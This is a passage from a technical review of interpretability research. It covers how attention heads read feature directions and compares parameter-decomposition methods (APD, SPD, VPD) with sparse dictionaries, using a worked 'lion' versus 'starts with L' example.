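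Merullo and colleagues found one- and two-dimensional channels of this kind for signals that affect a later head's queries or values, but not for signals that affect its keys. They also relied on earlier research into which heads interact. Their method doesn't transfer directly to the many newer models that rotate queries and keys according to position, because a head in those models has no fixed $\Omega$.

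*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested whether the singular vectors coincide with features by adding an attention head to a toy model of superposition with 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head was trained to attend when one feature was present in the querying token and another in the earlier token. Nearly all of $\Omega$ then consisted of one pair of singular vectors, which lined up with the two features. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features with different strengths, and all 20 lined up with singular vectors. The features the head used also became perpendicular to the rest.

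For a head with one pair of features, they prove that the singular vector on each side is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_k w_k w_k^\top\Big)^{-1} w_1,$$

where $w_1$ is the feature that the head looks for and the sum runs over all features on that side. If the features spread evenly through the space, this is just the direction $w_1$. If they overlap, it is not. With the directions $p$ and $c$, the formula gives $p$ for a head that looks for the parent. With the merged directions $p$ and $p + c$, it gives $p - c$. This agrees with the earlier link between directions read and directions summed, and it means that one should not take a head's reading direction for a decoder direction without checking the overlaps.

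Singular vectors cannot represent every arrangement of features. A head's key-side singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they cannot include both "elephant" and "size" if those two directions overlap. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding vectors within the plane they span works equally well. Franco and colleagues report that a few singular components account for a head's attention in GPT-2 and Pythia, which is consistent with features aligning with singular vectors. This shows that a head uses few directions on a given token, but not that each direction is a feature.

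*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a variable the researcher chooses. The method compares query and key vectors when the two tokens match on this variable and when they don't, holding everything else fixed. The difference isolates the subspace in which the head compares the variable. In toy heads with two known variables, the method found the right number of dimensions for each as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the two subspaces moved all the attention from one token to another, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

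The toy heads didn't always treat the chosen variables as units. A head with enough room split each variable into its independent coordinates, while a head with too little mixed the two variables. Lee and colleagues conclude that what a researcher calls a feature may not match the unit in which the model represents it. They also found low-dimensional subspaces for categories of words in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, but a clear subspace for a category does not establish that the head treats the category as a unit.

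Heads also differ in how many directions they use. *Attend at the Right Resolution* is a method for making attention cheaper, and *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) keeps a different number of singular directions for each head, because the strengths can fall off at different rates. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes a head's score in terms of SAE latents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z_j\, s_{ij} + \text{offset terms}.$$

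Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ on the querying token, $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$ on the earlier token, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number for that pair of latents. Each head has its own table of these numbers.

In the "lion" example, this means that a mismatch between head and dictionary adds three extra connections instead of one. A head that checks whether both tokens start with L has $\Omega = p\,p^\top$. Its table has one non-zero entry with the parent-plus-child dictionary and four with the merged one, because each merged latent on one side interacts with each on the other. For a head that compares $p - c$ with $p - c$, the counts are reversed. If all readers are heads of this kind, in the same four groups as before, the totals differ by $3(a - e)$, so the condition for preferring the parent-plus-child dictionary is unchanged.

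These experiments show that single heads read few directions and that different heads read different ones. They do not compare how several later components use one family of related concepts, and Bushnaq's argument depends on that comparison. One could take a family such as animals in a single layer, find the subspace that its activations occupy, and collect the directions in it that any later head or neuron reads. If these directions fall into no more groups than the subspace has dimensions, one dictionary could give every later component a single connection. If there are many more groups than dimensions, the layer would resemble the example with a thousand animals and fifty attributes.

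## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

An attention head or neuron reads a particular direction because its weights contain that direction. Bushnaq's proposal relies on this by first decomposing the weights into circuits, then taking the features to be whatever those circuits read. The pieces of a weight matrix must add up to the matrix, not to $h$, so one piece can read "elephant" and another "size" without counting anything twice.

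The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$. It turns $h$ into $(v \cdot h)\,u$, so it reads along $v$ and writes along $u$. But a matrix of higher rank can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways, as the earlier example of $V U^\top$ showed. This approach therefore also needs rules for choosing one decomposition.

### Three requirements

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose three criteria for the components. They must sum to the network's weights (faithfulness), as few of them as possible should matter on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). Using each neuron as a component is faithful, but the list is needlessly long and the neurons are polysemantic. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should represent that fact,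 even if it involves neurons in several layers. Deleting that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

On this account, a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so "cat or car" counts as a feature only if the network has a mechanism for it. But Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm, not as representations of the input, so the components need not supply a dictionary for $h$. They also don't expect the components to form an overcomplete basis of weight space, because a network can't implement more mechanisms than it has parameters. The directions that components read from or write to can still outnumber the dimensions of the activation space.

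### Attribution-based decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in the January 2025 paper, gives every component its own copy of all the weight matrices. Training penalises the squared difference between the sum of the components and the real weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. To encourage simplicity, it penalises each matrix in an active component by

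$$\sum_m \lambda_m^{\,s}, \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

where the $\lambda_m$ are the matrix's singular values. As $s$ approaches zero, this sum approaches the matrix's rank.

In the toy network that arranges five features in a pentagon, the obvious mechanisms are the five columns of the weight matrix, one for each feature. The columns APD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones but were about 11 per cent too short. Singular value decomposition could have found at most two components, because the matrix has rank two. With 40 features in ten dimensions, APD's cosine similarity was 0.996 and its columns were about 6 per cent too short.

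A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. APD learned a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second one. Deleting half of the components usually changed the output little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but much more otherwise. When the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

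These results required extensive tuning. The researcher has to choose in advance how many components should be active, and gradients can poorly approximate the effect of deleting a component. In the pentagon network, APD worked only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

### Random ablations

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the network-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. Its method, SPD, also replaces gradient attributions with a direct test of whether the network still works without a given piece.

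For each piece $i$ and input $x$, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

$$m_i = g_i(x) + (1 - g_i(x))\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays on. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full, so the output has to remain correct whatever its strength. A penalty on $\sum_i |g_i(x)|^q$, with $q > 0$, pushes the predicted importances down. The number of important pieces therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

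SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models from the APD paper and in two harder ones, without the shrinkage. It splits a mechanism that spans several matrices or has a higher rank into several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards. Grouping them is easy in toy models because the right grouping is known.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it. SPD found one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix, which matches the expected two-step circuit. The second value matrix had 11 pieces, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

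They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 pieces were active. Removing certain directions from the first MLP layer sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport in one sentence and affected the other sentence much less. But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the deletion removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

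### Adversarial ablations

Random ablation strengths rarely produce the worst combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) found that decompositions trained only on random ablations could give worse-than-random predictions when the ablations were carefully chosen. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the values of $r_i$ that change the output most.

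Testing ablations in every combination matters because it rules out a lookup table. One could invent a separate component for every training example, make it produce the right output there, and label it unimportant on all other examples. A final component could make up the difference between the sum of these components and the real weights. This decomposition would satisfy faithfulness and use one component per example, but it would not explain how the network works. It fails when the supposedly unimportant components are partly switched on.

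VPD also adds a penalty on how often each piece is important. If piece $i$ has importance 1 on a share $f_i$ of a batch of $N$ tokens and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$\sum_i f_i \log_2(1 + N f_i).$$

The penalty for one piece that matters on half of all tokens is larger than the total penalty for two pieces that each matter on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because a rank-one piece sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

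VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used and an average of 205 were needed per token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's cross-entropy loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute.

A single piece can span several attention heads. One query piece and one key piece, both important on nearly every token, together make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Deleting the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while deleting other query pieces had little effect. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have to describe the same mechanism several times.

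The decomposition was only partly robust to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some of this divergence may be unavoidable, because inactive circuits in a network with superposition each add a little noise, and an adversary could keep only those whose noise has the same sign. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the method with ablations shared across a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on a single token. They don't know how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

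### Feature splitting and different seeds

Braun and colleagues argue that weight decomposition should not split features as dictionaries do. Suppose a layer computes a $d$-dimensional linear map. A transcoder can keep adding narrower latents to describe the map more sparsely. APD should find a single $d$-dimensional component, because the components would no longer sum to the weights if more specialised ones were added.

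The experiment with VPD supports this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count excludes pieces that fire less than once per million tokens, which may be why it is lower than the 10,000 above. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. Of the latents in a 4,000-latent transcoder, 57 per cent had more than one close match in a 32,000-latent version. For VPD, 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest.

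Runs with different random seeds matched much less closely. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Method | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
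| Per-layer transcoder trained on the layer's output | 0.81 |

Before training, the VPD figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs did converge on something in common. But they came nowhere near converging on a single set of directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be a space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to the mechanism. If so, faithfulness doesn't single out a canonical basis.

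### The parent and its child in one matrix

None of this settles the case of "starts with L" and "lion". The following calculations for that case are not published results. Suppose a single matrix reads both features and writes the perpendicular unit vectors $p'$ and $c'$ in response, as in the transcoder example:

$$W = p'p^\top + c'c^\top.$$

The same matrix is also

$$W = p'(p - c)^\top + (p' + c')\,c^\top.$$

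Both lines are sums of two rank-one pieces. On a plain L word, $h = p$, and each pair needs only its first piece. On "lion", $h = p + c$, and the parent-plus-child pair needs both pieces, while the merged pair needs only its second because its first gives $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0$. The average number of important pieces per token is therefore 0.25 for the parent-plus-child pair and 0.20 for the merged one. These averages equal the L0 values of the corresponding SAE dictionaries.

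The adversary can't prevent this. On "lion", the merged pair's first piece outputs exactly zero, so any ablation of it leaves the output unchanged. The merged pair also passes every test that excludes the lookup table. Merging rearranges two pieces without adding a third, so the argument against feature splitting doesn't apply, and counting the pieces in use would not reveal the merge.

Now suppose the network really does read $p - c$ and $c$, with

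$$W = p'(p - c)^\top + c'c^\top.$$

These two pieces again need only 0.20 per token. Someone who identified features by the directions read would find $p - c$ and $c$ in both networks. The directions written would differ ($p' + c'$ in one, $c'$ in the other), but the method would still count "starts with L, except lion" as a feature of a network that reads the whole parent. It would therefore fail the earlier test with two sets of readers, at least for features of fixed strength.

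Superposition could make merging harder when a parent has many children. With 100 perpendicular children, the merged parent piece reads the vector $p - c_1 - \dots - c_{100}$, which is about ten times as long as $p$. It therefore picks up about ten times as much interference from unrelated features, and ablating it would disturb the output more.

### Separate matrices and varying strengths

The advantage of merging depends on having both readers in one matrix. This will often be the case, because one MLP input matrix contains the reading directions of every neuron in its layer. But suppose the parent's reader is in one layer and the child's is in another, and that $h$ passes between them unchanged. A rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix, so no piece can write both responses. The closest thing to merging is to split the parent's reader:

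$$p'p^\top = p'(p - c)^\top + p'c^\top.$$

One piece now handles plain L words and the other handles "lion". The number of important pieces stays the same, since each L word still needs one of them.

Merging also loses its advantage if the strengths of the parent and child vary independently. On a "lion" token with $h = a\,p + b\,c$, the piece that reads $p - c$ receives $a - b$, so the network usually needs that piece. The table assumes importance is either 0 or 1. Its frequency penalty is based on 32,768 tokens per batch, as in the VPD experiment, and "merged" includes the split reader.

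| Readers | Strengths | Important pieces, parent-plus-child | Important pieces, merged | Frequency penalty, parent-plus-child | Frequency penalty, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | Fixed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| One matrix | Varying | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Two matrices | Fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.07 | 2.91 |
| Two matrices | Varying | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.07 | 3.60 |

When strengths are fixed, the frequency penalty further discourages keeping the parent intact. In a single matrix, it adds to the advantage of merging, and with two matrices, it breaks the tie in favour of splitting the parent's reader. This happens because the penalty rewards replacing a frequent piece with rarer ones, whether that piece contains two unrelated circuits or one general feature.

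When the strengths vary slightly, merging becomes an approximation. If the ablation leaves a share $m$ of the piece that reads $p - c$, the output is off by $(1 - m)(a - b)$ along $p'$. The average of $(1 - m)^2$ is one third for random $m$, but an adversary can raise it to one by setting $m = 0$. The squared error from merging is therefore three times as large under adversarial ablation as under random ablation. VPD's adversary helps protect the parent, but only where the parent's strength differs from the child's and the output depends on the difference.

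With one matrix and fully varying strengths, there are infinitely many ties. For every number $t$,

$$W = p'(p + t c)^\top + (c' - t p')\,c^\top,$$

and apart from special cases, each of these pairs has the same number of important pieces and the same frequency penalty. The parent-plus-child pair has $t = 0$ and the merged pair has $t = -1$. Two training runs could land on different values of $t$ and be equally faithful, so this is one possible source of the disagreement between seeds.

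APD's penalty on singular values would break the tie. Both pieces have the singular value $\sqrt{1 + t^2}$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. But this preference for an unbroken parent depends on lengths and angles, which a change of basis can alter. Also, with fixed strengths, the merged pair has the lower penalty whenever the exponent $s$ is below about 0.64. SPD and VPD don't use this penalty because all their pieces have rank one.

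### Cost, simplicity and data

APD is impractical for large networks because each component takes as much memory as the network itself. Rank-one pieces take far less memory, but estimating their importance requires a lot of computation. VPD's importance predictor is itself a transformer. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Training VPD used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the original model. Applying VPD to a new model also requires tuning several settings, especially the weight of the importance penalty and the two learning rates. If the penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too weak, too many pieces stay active.

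Such a powerful predictor could also do some of the computation itself, by setting strengths that steer the model to the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on outputs produced by using the importances directly as strengths would give almost perfect reconstruction without capturing more of the model's computation. The random and adversarial ablations limit this by replacing the predictor's strengths with others.

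The comparison with transcoders depends on the training objective too. VPD preserved predictions better than transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output, but sometimes did worse than transcoders trained on the model's final output. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders of the second kind raised the loss by about 0.23 when tested as they had been trained, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when they were inserted into the model in a different way, their errors grew by a factor of 3 to 20, while VPD's hardly changed. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to the model's own computation, but it doesn't show which of several faithful decompositions is the right one.

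Simplicity is the least settled of the three requirements. Rank depends on how the network divides its computation into layers, so APD can penalize the same computation more if it is spread over two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component is, and they regard the rank limit and the frequency penalty as provisional substitutes. In the "lion" example, these substitutes partly determine whether the general feature stays whole.

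Importance also depends on the data. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, training can write new computation into the unused pieces, and this computation doesn't explain the original model. They added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time, so that the decomposed model can't rely on such pieces.

The same weights can have different decompositions on different data, even with plenty of data and a perfect fit. Suppose "lion" sometimes occurred without its parent, so that $h = c$. On those tokens, the parent-plus-child pair would need one piece, while the merged pair would need two. If these tokens made up more than 5 per cent of all tokens, the parent-plus-child pair would need fewer pieces on average.
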